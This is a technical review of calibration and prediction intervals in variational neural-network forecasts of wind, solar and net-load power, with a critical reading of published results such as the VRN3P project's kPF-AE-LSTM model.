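For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each megawatt by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 to the score. An interval from 2 to 10 MW scores 8 if the outcome is 3 MW and 28 if it is 1 MW. A narrower interval from 4 to 8 MW scores 24 if the outcome is 3 MW.

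Lower is better for both scores, and both are "proper", which means that forecasters can't expect to score better by stating something other than what they believe. But the interval score for a wide interval is more sensitive to the tails than the CRPS is. The earlier group of wind farms had a true standard deviation of 50 MW and a stated one of 40 MW. If the errors are normal and the forecast is unbiased, this raises the average CRPS from 28.2 to 28.5 MW, which is about 1% and easy to miss. Yet the same error cut the 90% interval's coverage to 81%, and it puts output below the stated 1% quantile 3.1% of the time. The interval score rises by about 6% for the 90% interval and about 16% for the 98% interval.

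Flanagan and colleagues warn that a model can have a competitive CRPS and still be miscalibrated, and their solar results support this. Adding a second network to model the errors of a recurrent network cut its CRPS by about a third on average, but in three of four comparisons the coverage of the 95% intervals moved further from 95%. For hour-ahead forecasts in Austin, it went from 92.6% to 92.5%. They also report that the two-network model passed a test for a flat PIT histogram, which is hard to reconcile with that coverage. If 7.5% of outcomes are outside the 95% interval, the outermost 5% of the histogram holds 1.5 times as many values as it should.

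Calibration and sharpness can also change while the CRPS stays almost the same. Zelikman, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Short-Term Solar Irradiance Forecasting Using Calibrated Probabilistic Models*, adjusted a tree-based forecast after training. Its average calibration error fell from 0.040 to 0.031, but a measure of its spread rose from 0.192 to 0.215. For forecasts up to an hour ahead, the CRPS changed by no more than 0.2 watts per square metre at any of the seven stations. An operator might well prefer the wider, better-calibrated version but would have no reason to choose it based on the CRPS alone.

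### Why a higher "probability between bounds" is not better

Sen and colleagues use a measure called "probability between bounds" for their net-load forecasts. It is the share of outcomes within one standard deviation of the forecast mean, so it is the coverage of one interval. They treat an increase in this share as an improvement.

If a normal forecast is calibrated, 68.3% of observations fall within one stated standard deviation of the forecast mean. Doubling every stated standard deviation raises this share to 95.4% but makes the forecast worse. Enormous intervals would contain 100% of observations.

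In the day-ahead comparison, the probability between bounds was 62.3% for a convolutional LSTM and 84.1% for a VRNN. If the errors are normal, the target is 68.3%, so the LSTM is 6 points too low and the VRNN is 16 points too high. The VRNN's stated standard deviation would then be about 1.4 times too large. The VRNN may still be the better forecast because its CRPS was much lower, but its higher probability between bounds is not evidence of that. If the errors instead follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the target is about 76%.

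Shape probably does not fully explain the 86.3% score of the project's own model, kPF-AE-LSTM. At a site with a large share of solar power, its 50% intervals contained 75% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 99%, which suggests that both are too wide. Intervals that are too wide are safer than intervals that are too narrow, but an operator who relied on them would buy reserve it did not need.

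### Average, conditional and whole-day coverage

Prediction intervals can have the right coverage on average but be too narrow when large errors are most likely. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 40 MW in 80% of hours and 100 MW in the other 20%, when fronts are passing. A model that always gives a 90% interval of ±87 MW covers 97% of outcomes in the quiet hours and 62% in the unsettled ones, which averages to 90%. In the unsettled hours, output falls below the lower limit 19% of the time instead of 5%. In the quiet hours, the operator pays for reserve that it hardly ever uses.

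Average coverage would be enough for an operator that held the same reserve all year, but one that buys a different amount for each half-hour needs the right coverage given what it knows when it buys. This is called conditional coverage. Checking it means measuring coverage separately for high forecast wind, each season and each number of hours ahead. Pinson and colleagues also suggest splitting wind power forecasts by the level of predicted power.

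Coverage should be checked under conditions that the operator could have known in advance. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Semantic Context-Enhanced Ensemble Learning for Wind Power Ramp-Event Forecasting*, found that their intervals covered most outcomes well but did worse during ramps, which are large, fast changes in output. They attribute this to a local shift in the data. But they define ramps as the largest changes that actually happened, such as the top 10%, and this alone lowers coverage. If a calibrated forecast is always centred on current output and always has the same spread, the 10% of hours with the largest changes are exactly the hours that miss the 90% interval, so coverage during ramps is zero. A fairer test would select hours for which the weather forecast indicated a ramp.

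Some decisions depend on the whole day, and hourly coverage does not determine how often all 24 outcomes fall inside their intervals. If each hour has 90% coverage and misses are independent, this happens on only 8% of days. Real errors persist from hour to hour, so misses bunch together and more days have none. The share could then be anywhere from 8% to 90%.

An operator deciding whether to start a slow plant, or how full to keep a battery, can test the scenarios on the quantity that matters for that decision. For a battery, this might be the largest energy shortfall over any four hours of the day. The operator calculates it for each of the 1,000 scenarios and for the actual day, then notes where the actual figure ranks among the scenario figures. Over many days, the histogram of those ranks should be flat, like a PIT histogram.

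### How much a year of data can show

A year of hourly forecasts provides fewer than 8,760 independent tests of calibration, because errors in nearby hours can share a cause. If a weather front arrives late, for example, a day-ahead forecast may be too high for six hours in a row. Gneiting and colleagues note that even for ideal forecasts made k steps ahead, PIT values up to k − 1 steps apart can be related. For hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead, that means values up to 23 hours apart.

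Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, call it a fallacy to assume that reliable forecasts must have independent PIT values. They illustrate this with almost 1,000 hours of wind speeds from Horns Rev, a Danish offshore wind farm. A forecast that uses the distribution of the whole record for every hour is perfectly reliable by construction, but its neighbouring PIT values are similar because the wind changes slowly. They add bars to the reliability diagram to show how far a perfectly reliable forecast could deviate from the diagonal, given the amount of data and the correlation between hours.

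The problem is worst in the tails. Wind output should fall below a 99% limit in only 1% of hours, or about 88 hours a year. If these misses were independent, a correct limit would usually produce between 69 and 106 of them. If they come in six-hour episodes, a year has only about 15 episodes, and the usual range widens to between about 43 and 133 hours. A year of data is then equivalent to about 1,460 independent tests, and an observed miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% is consistent with a correct limit.

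Checking the limit under particular conditions is even harder. If 20% of hours are windy, a correct limit produces about three episodes of misses a year in those hours, with roughly a 5% chance of none. If the true miss rate were double the stated one, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing three episodes or fewer in a year.

With six-hour episodes, measuring a 1% miss rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about seven years of data. Over that time the weather model, the turbines and the forecasting model would all probably change. Adding more wind farms helps less than proportionally, because one weather front that arrives late can affect all of them. Coverage at 80% is much easier to measure, but a model that is calibrated at 80% can still be wrong at 99%. An operator that relies on a 99% limit therefore has to assume a shape for the tail, and a year of good results does little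 to test that assumption.

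## Why might variational training give intervals that are too narrow or too wide?

A network trained with log-likelihood or CRPS should give calibrated intervals if it is flexible enough and has enough representative data. Both are proper scores, so the true distribution has the best expected score, and the network should learn the true spread along with the true mean.

Real networks don't match the true distribution exactly, but they can still be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, stated probabilities are close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment to them would lower the loss by much. A deep network can usually make such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so training has probably already made any that would help much. Something similar should hold for power output.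 If a decoder gives a standard deviation of 40 MW for the earlier group of wind farms, when the true value is 50 MW, multiplying every standard deviation it gives by 1.25 would raise the log-likelihood by about 0.06 per hour. A decoder that outputs the logarithm of its standard deviation can do this by changing a single weight.

However, the argument concerns the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. It also assumes the network can represent the adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression, a much less flexible model, ends up badly miscalibrated, although always predicting 50% would have been perfectly calibrated. A VRNN also maximises the evidence lower bound, which is usually below the log-likelihood, so the settings with the best bound may not have the best likelihood.

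### How the decoder learns its own spread

The clearest evidence from power data concerns overtraining. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, trained networks on ten-minute records from a 3.6 MW turbine. One network had random weights and was fitted by Bayes by Backprop to only 10% of the training records. When they raised the training limit from 800 to 3,200 passes through those records, the network's CRPS improved from 57 to 38 kW, but the coverage of its 90% intervals fell from 95.2% to 85.5% and its negative log-likelihood worsened from −2.17 to 13.4.

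This happened in their ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks. When the networks were trained on 10% of the records, further training roughly halved the squared error on those records but hardly changed it on other records from the same period. The decoder fits its standard deviation to its training errors, which had become much smaller than its errors on new data would be, so coverage fell to 86.7%.

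With all the training records, the intervals were more often too wide. The 90% intervals covered 91.4% of outcomes for Bayes by Backprop, 95.5% for the ensembles and 96.9% for a method that randomly switches off weights. These networks were not recurrent, and they estimated current power from current wind speed, so the figures don't apply directly to a day-ahead VRNN. The same check still works for a VRNN, which is to compare the errors on training records with those on later records. If the gap is large, the usual remedies are more data and earlier stopping, with the stopping point chosen by log-likelihood or interval score as well as CRPS.

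A normal decoder can also learn too wide a spread because it predicts the mean poorly. Each record's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the mean is proportional to (x − μₓ)/σₓ². For the same error, an hour with a predicted standard deviation of 100 MW therefore has a hundredth of the influence of one with 10 MW. The network can assign a large spread to a difficult stretch, after which training does little to improve the mean there. In Chen and Yu's synthetic test, an ensemble gave a standard deviation of about 4 at the noisiest point, where the true value was 3. Weighting the records more evenly removed most of the excess.

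### Random weights with too little spread

Bayes by Backprop treats the weights as independent, but the data usually link them, because a change in one can make up for a change in another. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian, 2023) proves that, when the true distribution is normal, an independent approximation understates the variance of the individual components. Changing the fitting criterion would not fully fix this, because *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that an independent approximation to linked quantities can match at most one of three common measures of their uncertainty.

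One might expect the resulting intervals to be too narrow everywhere. But Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that forecasts on familiar inputs can be too uncertain. Consider a linear forecast that uses wind readings from two masts. In all 50 training records the masts agree, with both reading 1 or both reading −1 in standardised units. The data pin down the sum of the two weights but leave their difference almost free. With a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the variance of the forecast mean is:

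| Today's readings | Exact calculation | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Masts agree (1 and 1) | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Masts disagree (1 and −1) | 2.00 | 0.039 |

When the masts' readings agree, the approximation doubles the variance, but the increase is small compared with the noise variance of 1. When they disagree, perhaps because one mast has iced up, the approximation gives a fiftieth of the correct variance, and a 90% interval covers only about 67% of outcomes.

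Odgers and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, treating the weights as independent never gives less predictive variance than the exact calculation when averaged over inputs like those in training. Scaling down all the weight variances therefore improves the intervals on ordinary days but worsens them on unusual ones. Measuring coverage separately on unusual inputs reveals this problem, and an approximation that allows correlations between weights addresses its cause.

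On Chen and Yu's turbine, the variance between networks sampled by Bayes by Backprop was less than 1% of the average variance those networks predicted for power itself. The method that switches off weights gave a variance between networks 58 times higher. If Bayes by Backprop understated the variance between networks, the error would thus have changed its intervals very little on ordinary days.

A VRNN has fixed weights, but its encoder has a similar weakness. Hajiramezanali, Hasanzadeh and colleagues (2019) note in *Semi-Implicit Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* that normal distributions tend to understate the spread of the latent values that could explain a record. Forecasts don't draw from the encoder, so this affects the intervals only through what the prior and decoder learn from it. It is unclear from theory whether the intervals end up too narrow.

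### When the decoder ignores the latent variable

The hidden state of a VRNN receives recent power values directly, so the network can forecast reasonably well without its latent variable. Havtorn and colleagues point out that training can then produce a network that uses only the deterministic path from one step to the next. In this case, known as posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution matches the prior for every input, the divergence penalty falls to zero, and the decoder's output no longer depends on the latent samples.

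For a linear model, *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) gives an exact condition. A latent direction collapses when

β·σₓ² ≥ ζ²

where β is the weight on the divergence (normally 1), σₓ² is the decoder variance, and ζ² measures how much variation in the data that direction could explain. Noisy data therefore make collapse more likely, which suggests that hourly wind power is more exposed to it than clean audio. Letting training set the decoder variance is not enough to prevent collapse. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) finds that letting it set the encoder variance can be one of the causes, contrary to an earlier result.

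Posterior collapse does not necessarily harm calibration. *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (2019) explains that in a linear model the best decoder variance reflects the variance that the latent variables do not capture. For the group of wind farms, the latent variable contributed a standard deviation of 30 MW and the decoder 40 MW. After a collapse, training can raise the decoder's standard deviation to 50 MW, which keeps the 90% interval at ±82 MW. If an engineer has fixed the decoder's standard deviation at 40 MW, the interval's coverage falls to 81%.

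The shape of the distribution can be wrong even when its variance is right. In the earlier example of a front that comes early or late, output was about 30 MW above or below the central forecast. For a single normal distribution with the right variance, the 90% interval covers practically every outcome, but the 50% interval covers only about 3%.

Intervals for the total output of several farms can also be too narrow. Suppose ten farms have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 10 MW each and a correlation of 0.5 between any two. The error in their total then has a standard deviation of 74 MW. If the latent variable was the only source of that correlation and it collapses, a decoder that draws each farm's output independently gives a standard deviation of only 32 MW. The 90% interval for the total then covers about half of outcomes, even though the intervals for individual farms are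 well calibrated.

Experiments support this concern. Lai, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Re-examination of the Role of Latent Variables in Sequence Modeling*, revisited speech tests in which latent-variable networks had beaten ordinary recurrent ones. Each time step held 200 sound samples, which the decoder treated as independent. On one dataset the latent-variable network had a log-likelihood of 69,296 and the ordinary one 32,745. When each step held a single, widely spaced sample, the ordinary network scored higher, at 20,655 to 14,469. The latent variable had mainly helped by linking values within a step, and an ordinary network that modelled those links directly did better still. A single wind farm has only one value per step, so a VRNN may gain little there, while a forecast for many farms has more correlation to capture. Lai and colleagues measured likelihood, not calibration.

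An average divergence close to zero is the usual sign of collapse. Hajiramezanali and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.0 for a standard model on two text collections, compared with 4.2 and 1.6 for their own model. A common remedy is to give the divergence a small weight at the start of training and raise it gradually, so that the decoder learns to use the latent variable before the full penalty applies.

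### Different latent values in training and in forecasts

Liu and colleagues warn that forecasts can suffer because the model draws latent values from the prior when forecasting but from the encoder in training. For the wind farms, the decoder's standard deviation of 40 MW covers only the error that remains once the encoder has provided a latent value. The other 30 MW has to come from the prior. If the prior's distribution is half as wide as it should be, it contributes 15 MW, the total standard deviation is 43 MW and the 90% interval covers 84% of outcomes. If it is twice as wide as it should be, the total is 72 MW and coverage is 98%. A model can fit well in training and still give forecast intervals with the wrong width or centre.

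The divergence term pulls the prior and encoder together but rarely makes them equal. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *VLBM*, derive a limit on forecast error that includes the remaining gap between them. A standard VRNN encoder also leaves out all later data. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) shows that giving an encoder too few inputs makes its approximation worse, and finds the effect on three real datasets.

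Haq found that, in a VRNN forecasting air temperature 36 hours ahead, the squared error grew much faster than the predicted variance in the hours where that variance was largest. The intervals in those hours were therefore probably too narrow. The experiment does not show whether variational training was the cause, and the result may not hold for power forecasts.

An engineer can look for the mismatch by pooling the encoder's latent values over a test period and comparing them with draws from the prior. Calibration tests should use only draws from the prior. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues remove the mismatch by giving the encoder only past data. But a latent draw then contains no information about the outcome, so if it moves the decoder's mean, it adds error during training. If the true standard deviation is 50 MW and the draws move the mean by 30 MW, the decoder learns a standard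 deviation of √(50² + 30²) = 58 MW. The forecast then includes the 30 MW a second time, which raises the total to √(58² + 30²) = 66 MW. Training can avoid the added error by ignoring the draws, which is posterior collapse again. This follows from the training objective and hasn't been shown with power data.

### Errors that build up along a path

When a VRNN feeds its samples back in as inputs, a small error in its estimate of how long deviations persist can grow. Suppose wind output keeps 90% of its deviation from normal each hour and adds a random change with a standard deviation of 10 MW. After 24 hours, the true standard deviation of output is about 23 MW.

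Suppose 90% of a deviation carries over from one hour to the next, but the network learns 80%. It would pass most tests one hour ahead, because its spread is 10.3 MW instead of 10 MW. After 24 hours, however, its spread is only 17 MW, and its 90% interval covers about 78% of outcomes. A network that learns 95% gives intervals that are too wide, with a 24-hour spread of 31 MW and coverage of 97%. Sampled paths can also take the hidden state into conditions that never occurred in training, where the network's behaviour is hard to predict.

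Liu and colleagues cite evidence of such build-up from language models, so it is an inference that it also occurs in power forecasting. Plotting coverage against the number of hours ahead should reveal it. To reduce it, engineers can mix real readings with samples in training, train on whole multi-hour paths, or forecast each horizon directly. However, separate forecasts for each hour do not give multi-hour scenarios.

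### Output that cannot go below zero or above capacity

Cutting off a normal decoder's samples at zero and at capacity removes the impossible values but does not correct the rest of the distribution. For example, on windy evenings a 12 MW farm might run at full power 60% of the time and otherwise be equally likely to produce anything from 6 to 12 MW. Its mean output would be 10.8 MW, with a standard deviation of 1.8 MW. A normal distribution with those values has a 90% interval from 7.8 to 13.8 MW.

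That interval covers 88% of outcomes, which is close to the intended share, but all the misses are on one side. Output can never exceed the upper limit, and it falls below the lower limit 12% of the time instead of 5%. An operator buying upward reserve would be short more than twice as often as planned. Near zero output, the errors reverse and the lower limit is too low.

Exact zeros cause another problem. Solar output is zero every night, and turbines often stand still. If a decoder predicts exactly zero in those hours, its likelihood rises without limit as its standard deviation shrinks. Havtorn and colleagues describe this flaw for normal distributions on speech data, where modellers usually guard against it by setting a minimum variance. On power data, it could make intervals far too narrow at dawn or just before the wind picks up. A PIT histogram for hours with forecasts near zero or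 full power should show both problems. Remedies include a distribution confined to the range from zero to capacity, with separate probabilities for exactly zero and exactly full output. A working latent variable can also help by skewing the distribution.

### Weather forecasts treated as certain

A model trained on measured wind speeds could give intervals that are too narrow when it runs on forecast ones, and Chen and Yu's experiments indicate by how much. When their ensemble forecast ten minutes ahead from past power alone, its 90% intervals averaged 543 kW wide. Adding measured wind speeds, including the speed at the target time, cut the average width to 266 kW, while coverage stayed at 95.5%. Between 82% and 88% of the reduction in squared error, depending on the method, came from wind speeds of 6 to 12 m/s, where a small change in speed has a large effect on power.

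A day-ahead forecaster doesn't have that measurement. If power rises by 500 kW for each extra 1 m/s, and the wind forecast has a standard error of 1 m/s, the wind error alone gives the power forecast a standard error of 500 kW. An interval of ±133 kW would then cover only about a fifth of outcomes. The real loss of coverage should be smaller, because the model's intervals are wider than average on this steep part of the curve. Chen and Yu did not run their models on forecast wind speeds, so this loss is inferred from the interval widths. Testing with archived weather forecasts can reveal it, and training on them usually fixes it. If the weather service later upgrades its model, the intervals can become too wide, because they still reflect the old model's larger errors.

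### Changes after training

The argument for trusting the training assumes that new data resemble the training data. In Chen and Yu's synthetic test, the networks were trained on inputs from 0 to 10, and for inputs between 10 and 15 the 90% intervals of all three methods covered only 30 to 35% of outcomes. The sampled networks disagreed more outside the training range, but they also predicted much the same wrong mean, and disagreement between networks does not measure a shared error.

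Unusual weather may have little effect on the model even when it appears in the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the influence of rare events on each training update shrinks in proportion to their share of the data. If icing occurs in 1% of hours, the other 99% largely determine what the network learns. Their proof concerns squared error, but the same should apply to the predicted spread. Giving rare conditions more weight, or checking them separately, helps only if there are enough examples.

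Changes in equipment are easier to handle. If a wind farm grows by half and the model still forecasts in megawatts, the true standard deviation of the errors could be 60 MW while the model's estimate is still 40 MW. The 90% intervals would then cover about 73% of outcomes, even if the mean forecast were corrected. Forecasting output as a share of installed capacity mostly solves this for a wind farm whose capacity is on record. Rooftop solar is harder because the operator may have only an estimate of installed capacity.

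Curtailment, an instruction to produce less than the wind or sun would allow, can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. If it becomes common after training, output falls below the lower limit more often than stated. If the training data contain many unmarked curtailed hours, the model learns that strong wind sometimes means low output, and its intervals for available power become too wide. Chen and Yu's turbine sometimes recorded zero power at 10 to 15 m/s, which curtailment or a shutdown for repairs could explain. All three methods generally gave those cases more variance than high-output cases at similar speeds. Recording curtailment separately lets the engineer forecast available power and then subtract the planned curtailment.

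## How well have these models done on solar, wind and net-load data?

Published errors for variational models on power data are low, but few studies measured coverage, and some of the tests were probably too easy. The most detailed results come from VRN3P, the US net-load project. The Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories ran it from 2021 to 2023 with Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon. They aimed for a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 2% in day-ahead forecasts for networks with a lot of rooftop solar. MAPE is the average size of the error as a share of the actual value.

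### How the VRN3P model works

In the project's model, kPF-AE-LSTM, an autoencoder compresses the last five days of 15-minute readings into a code of 20 numbers. A mathematical operator then generates new codes that resemble those from the training data, and an LSTM turns the codes into a mean and a standard deviation for each quarter-hour of the next day.

The operator replaces the random draws of a variational autoencoder, whose encoder and prior may not match. Sen and colleagues avoid that mismatch by calculating a direct link between random numbers and codes. Let K hold the similarities between the codes of n training records, L the similarities between n random draws, and V the similarities between those draws and a new one. Then

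s = L · (K + nI)⁻¹ · V

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of s is a weight for one training record, and the new code is a weighted average of the codes with the largest weights. Once the autoencoder is trained, this step needs no further training, which helps to make the model fast.

The variational part is in the LSTM, whose weights are fitted by Bayes by Backprop. This makes the weights random instead of the states, so most of the VRN3P results are evidence about a different kind of model from a VRNN.

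### Errors for individual buildings

The first tests used data from 198 buildings in the north-western United States, recorded between September 2018 and December 2020. Sen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five sites near one Oregon weather station. Each site's solar panels produced between zero and half of the energy the site used in a year. The baseline was a probabilistic convolutional LSTM, a simpler model that detects short patterns in the readings and also outputs a distribution.

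The table gives the day-ahead results for winter. In each pair, the baseline comes first and kPF-AE-LSTM second.

| Solar share of annual energy | MAPE (%) | CRPS | Outcomes within one standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3 / 5.8 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 59.2 / 87.7 |
| 10% | 15.6 / 6.1 | 0.43 / 0.16 | 60.8 / 86.2 |
| 20% | 15.4 / 5.8 | 0.40 / 0.15 | 61.2 / 88.5 |
| 36% | 11.0 / 4.8 | 0.38 / 0.14 | 62.3 / 84.5 |
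| 50% | 10.5 / 4.8 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 67.7 / 85.6 |

Summer results were similar. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the full model's MAPE was between 4.1% and 4.9%, about half the baseline's.

The full model's lower CRPS is an advantage if the test was fair. Its higher share in the last column is not an advantage, because only about 68% of normal errors should fall within one standard deviation. The baseline's intervals were slightly too narrow at most sites, while the full model's standard deviations were about 1.4 to 1.6 times too large.

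The percentages are hard to reconcile with the errors in kilowatts. At the site with the most solar, the full model's average day-ahead error in summer was 0.84 kW and its MAPE was 5.1%, which implies a typical net load of about 16 kW. But Kundu and colleagues report that the seven solar customers at that weather station used about 70 MWh a year in total, a combined average of 8 kW. Net load at a solar site is also close to zero for much of the summer, which should push the MAPE up sharply. The project may have calculated the percentages on rescaled data. The MAPE column can help rank the two models, but it is poor evidence of how large the errors were relative to actual net load.

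Forecasting groups of 40 to 210 buildings reduced the MAPE to 2.2–3.1%. Some improvement is expected because errors at different buildings partly cancel, but larger groups did not do better than smaller ones. In winter, the CRPS was 0.10 for 40 buildings and 0.15 for 210. Between 90% and 94% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, so these intervals were probably too wide as well.

### The one direct test of a VRNN

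Sen and colleagues also tested a VRNN of the kind that Chung and colleagues designed, using it to forecast day-ahead net load. No other power study discussed here tests that design.

| Model | Weights (thousands) | Training time (s) | Average error (kW) | CRPS | Outcomes within one standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional LSTM | 47 | 6.0 | 1.34 | 0.41 | 62.3 |
| VRNN | 43 | 9.3 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 84.1 |
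| kPF-AE-LSTM | 25 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 86.3 |

The VRNN was slightly more accurate than the model meant to replace it, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, since the table gives only one result per model. The new model was clearly faster to train, taking less than a quarter of the time.

Both models beat the baseline by a wide margin, but its size is uncertain. A normal forecast's CRPS can't be lower than about 0.6 times its average absolute error, whatever its spread. The VRNN's CRPS is only 0.19 times its average error in kilowatts, so the two columns must be on different scales. If all three models share one CRPS scale, the baseline's CRPS must be at least 90% of its average error. A forecast with no spread would score 100%, and a normal forecast with 62% of outcomes within one standard deviation should score about 71%. The CRPS figures may therefore not be fully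 comparable, and the VRNN's 37% reduction in average error is probably a safer guide than its 61% reduction in CRPS.

### Overlap between training and test data

Net load changes with the seasons, so a model trained mostly on summer data might do badly in winter. To avoid this, Sen and colleagues cut the record into windows and repeatedly used three for training and the next for testing. In their illustration, each window starts one reading after the last.

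A day-ahead window has 480 input readings and 96 to forecast. If the real windows also moved forward one reading at a time, the training window just before a test window would contain 95 of its 96 target values, and the training window just after it would contain the remaining one. The inputs would be nearly identical too. A model could then score well by memorizing its training data, and its errors on a new day could be much larger.

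The overlap would also weaken the check on the intervals. Chen and Yu's overtrained networks lost coverage because their errors on new data were larger than their training errors. That loss can't appear if the test data are almost the same as the training data. The VRN3P intervals were too wide in the published test, but on new days they might be about right or too narrow.

The baseline presumably had the same advantage, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. But a model that memorises more easily would gain more from the overlap. A fairer test would set aside whole weeks in every season and leave a six-day gap, the length of one window, on either side.

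The day-ahead model used past measurements of temperature, humidity and wind direction, with neither a forecast nor the actual weather for the next day. It therefore had no direct information about whether the next day would be cloudy, which makes its small errors at sites with a lot of solar more surprising.

In another test, Sen and colleagues withheld net-load readings for three days but kept supplying measured weather. The lower limit of the 95% interval drifted from its normal position after about 2.7 days. An operator forecasting three days ahead would have only weather forecasts, so the intervals could become unreliable sooner.

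Kundu and colleagues later added random errors of up to 5% to the temperature readings. The change in the forecast grew with the square of the temperature error. In a related test, the model was most sensitive in January and July, when people use the most heating and cooling. These tests give some idea of how bad weather data affects the model's forecasts, but random errors do not reproduce real weather forecasts that are too warm or too cold for a whole day.

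### Forecasts for Portland feeders

A feeder is a local power line that serves a few hundred homes or more. The project built three simulated feeders from 2020 meter readings of Portland General Electric's customers. Solar supplied 20%, 30% or 50% of each feeder's annual energy. These shares are estimates, because most solar customers' meters did not record total generation. When the team checked its estimation method on customers with a separate solar meter, the method recovered about 75% of their annual generation on average.

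On the 20% feeder, the model's day-ahead MAPE was 1.48% over the year. A model trained from scratch on the 30% feeder had a MAPE of 1.57%. Transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one feeder to another, gave higher errors on the 30% feeder. Reusing the autoencoder from the 20% feeder and retraining only the LSTM gave 2.24%, and retraining the whole model on a quarter of the new data gave 2.15%.

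The models trained from scratch met the 2% MAPE target, and the transferred ones narrowly missed it. The project's final results omit the MAPE for the 50% feeder, although the target covered it. The reported 8.33-fold increase in training speed looks too high, because the time for one pass through the data fell from 3.35 to 0.56 seconds, a sixfold increase in speed. Kundu's *Deep Learning for Probabilistic Net-Load Forecasting* notes that transfer seems to work only between places with similar weather.

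An error of about 1.5% is surprisingly low for a single feeder. NESO's average day-ahead demand error in January 2025 was about 1.6% of the peak demand it forecast for 8 January, and national demand should be easier to forecast because forecast errors for millions of customers partly cancel out. The comparison is rough because the systems and seasons differ. If the feeder tests also used alternating windows, overlap could explain part of the low error.

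Kundu and colleagues do not report coverage or interval widths for the feeders. They also applied the model to the utility's whole territory, where the day-ahead errors had a standard deviation of 0.46% of peak net load. The project based its reserve estimates on that figure.

### A simpler model wins on hourly data

The project also tried its models on data from the Net-Load Forecasting Prize, although it was not an official entrant in the competition. The data consisted of one year of hourly readings each from Texas, Georgia, Oregon and Hawaii. That is 8,760 readings per place, compared with about 35,000 for a year of readings at 15-minute intervals.

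Here the simpler convolutional LSTM, the baseline in the earlier tests, beat the full kPF-AE-LSTM model everywhere. Its CRPS was about 0.05 to 0.075 in Texas, Georgia and Oregon, compared with 0.075 to 0.1 for kPF-AE-LSTM. In Hawaii, which had the most solar relative to peak load, the convolutional LSTM scored 0.154 and kPF-AE-LSTM about 0.2.

Two of the project's headline results come from this simpler model. They are skill scores, defined as

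skill = 1 − CRPS of the model / CRPS of a reference forecast

The reference produced a distribution from past readings. The simpler model's CRPS was 30% lower than the reference's in Texas (a skill of +0.3) and 8% lower in Georgia (+0.08). Kundu and colleagues credit these scores to the VRN3P model in their summary, but their detailed results show that the scores belong to the version without an autoencoder. The scores are also a snapshot from one day in October 2023. The 8% advantage in Georgia is small, given that a neural network was being compared with a summary of past data.

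Kundu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the smaller amount of data, since a complex model can overfit when data are limited. They also report that the full model does better on high-resolution data, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, overlapping windows may have helped the full model in the 15-minute tests. Repeating those tests with a clean split would help separate the two explanations.

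The team also compared the simpler model with a reference based on the previous 30 days, hour by hour, on the 20% solar feeder. From April to September, the simpler model's advantage was largest between 8 and 10 a.m. and between 4 and 6 p.m. It shrank between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., when solar output is highest, a weakness that a daily average would hide.

### Other models for solar and household demand

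Several groups have used random weights to forecast the output or net load of homes with solar panels. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Bayesian deep learning to capture uncertainty for residential net load forecasting*, made day-ahead forecasts from Australian smart-meter data. Grouping customers with similar patterns of use and giving the model separate readings of rooftop solar both improved the forecasts, and the method outperformed the alternatives they tried. Operators may find the separate readings hard to get, because many solar homes have only one meter.

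*A VAE-Bayesian Deep Learning Scheme for Solar Generation Forecasting* (Kaur, Islam and colleagues, 2021) studies the half-hourly solar output of a single Australian house. Its network is an LSTM that reads the series forwards and backwards and whose weights are random variables. A variational autoencoder compresses the weights from 76,422 to 2,022.

The smaller model did slightly better than the original. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.091 kWh, compared with 0.100 kWh for the original, but their interval scores were almost the same, at 0.3855 and 0.3860. Quantile regression, which forecasts quantiles directly, had an interval score of 1.44. The comparison does not include coverage, so it is unclear whether the variational model's intervals were calibrated or the quantile model was a weak competitor.

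Night hours probably make these scores look better, because the training and test sets together contain nearly every half-hour of the year. In a separate test on the nine peak hours of the day, the interval score was 2.83, about seven times as high. Leaving out the other 15 hours, even if they were all easy to predict, could raise the average by a factor of 2.7 at most, so the model must also have done worse in that test for some other reason.

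When Kaur and colleagues reduced the training share from 80% to 50% of the data, the root-mean-square error fell slightly and the interval score fell by 45%. This is hard to explain, because less training data should not normally help. The reason might be that the larger test set covers a different part of the year. If so, the scores depend heavily on the choice of test months.

In *A Bayesian Deep Learning Technique with an Advanced Divergence Scheme*, Kaur, Islam and Mahmud (2022) forecast the same house's output 48 half-hours ahead, using nine months of data for training and three for testing. Because the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence can understate the variance of the weights, they replaced it with one that has two adjustable settings. The root-mean-square error fell by 12%, from 0.0975 to 0.0860 kWh, but the interval score fell by 99%, from 1.74 to 0.0143 kWh.

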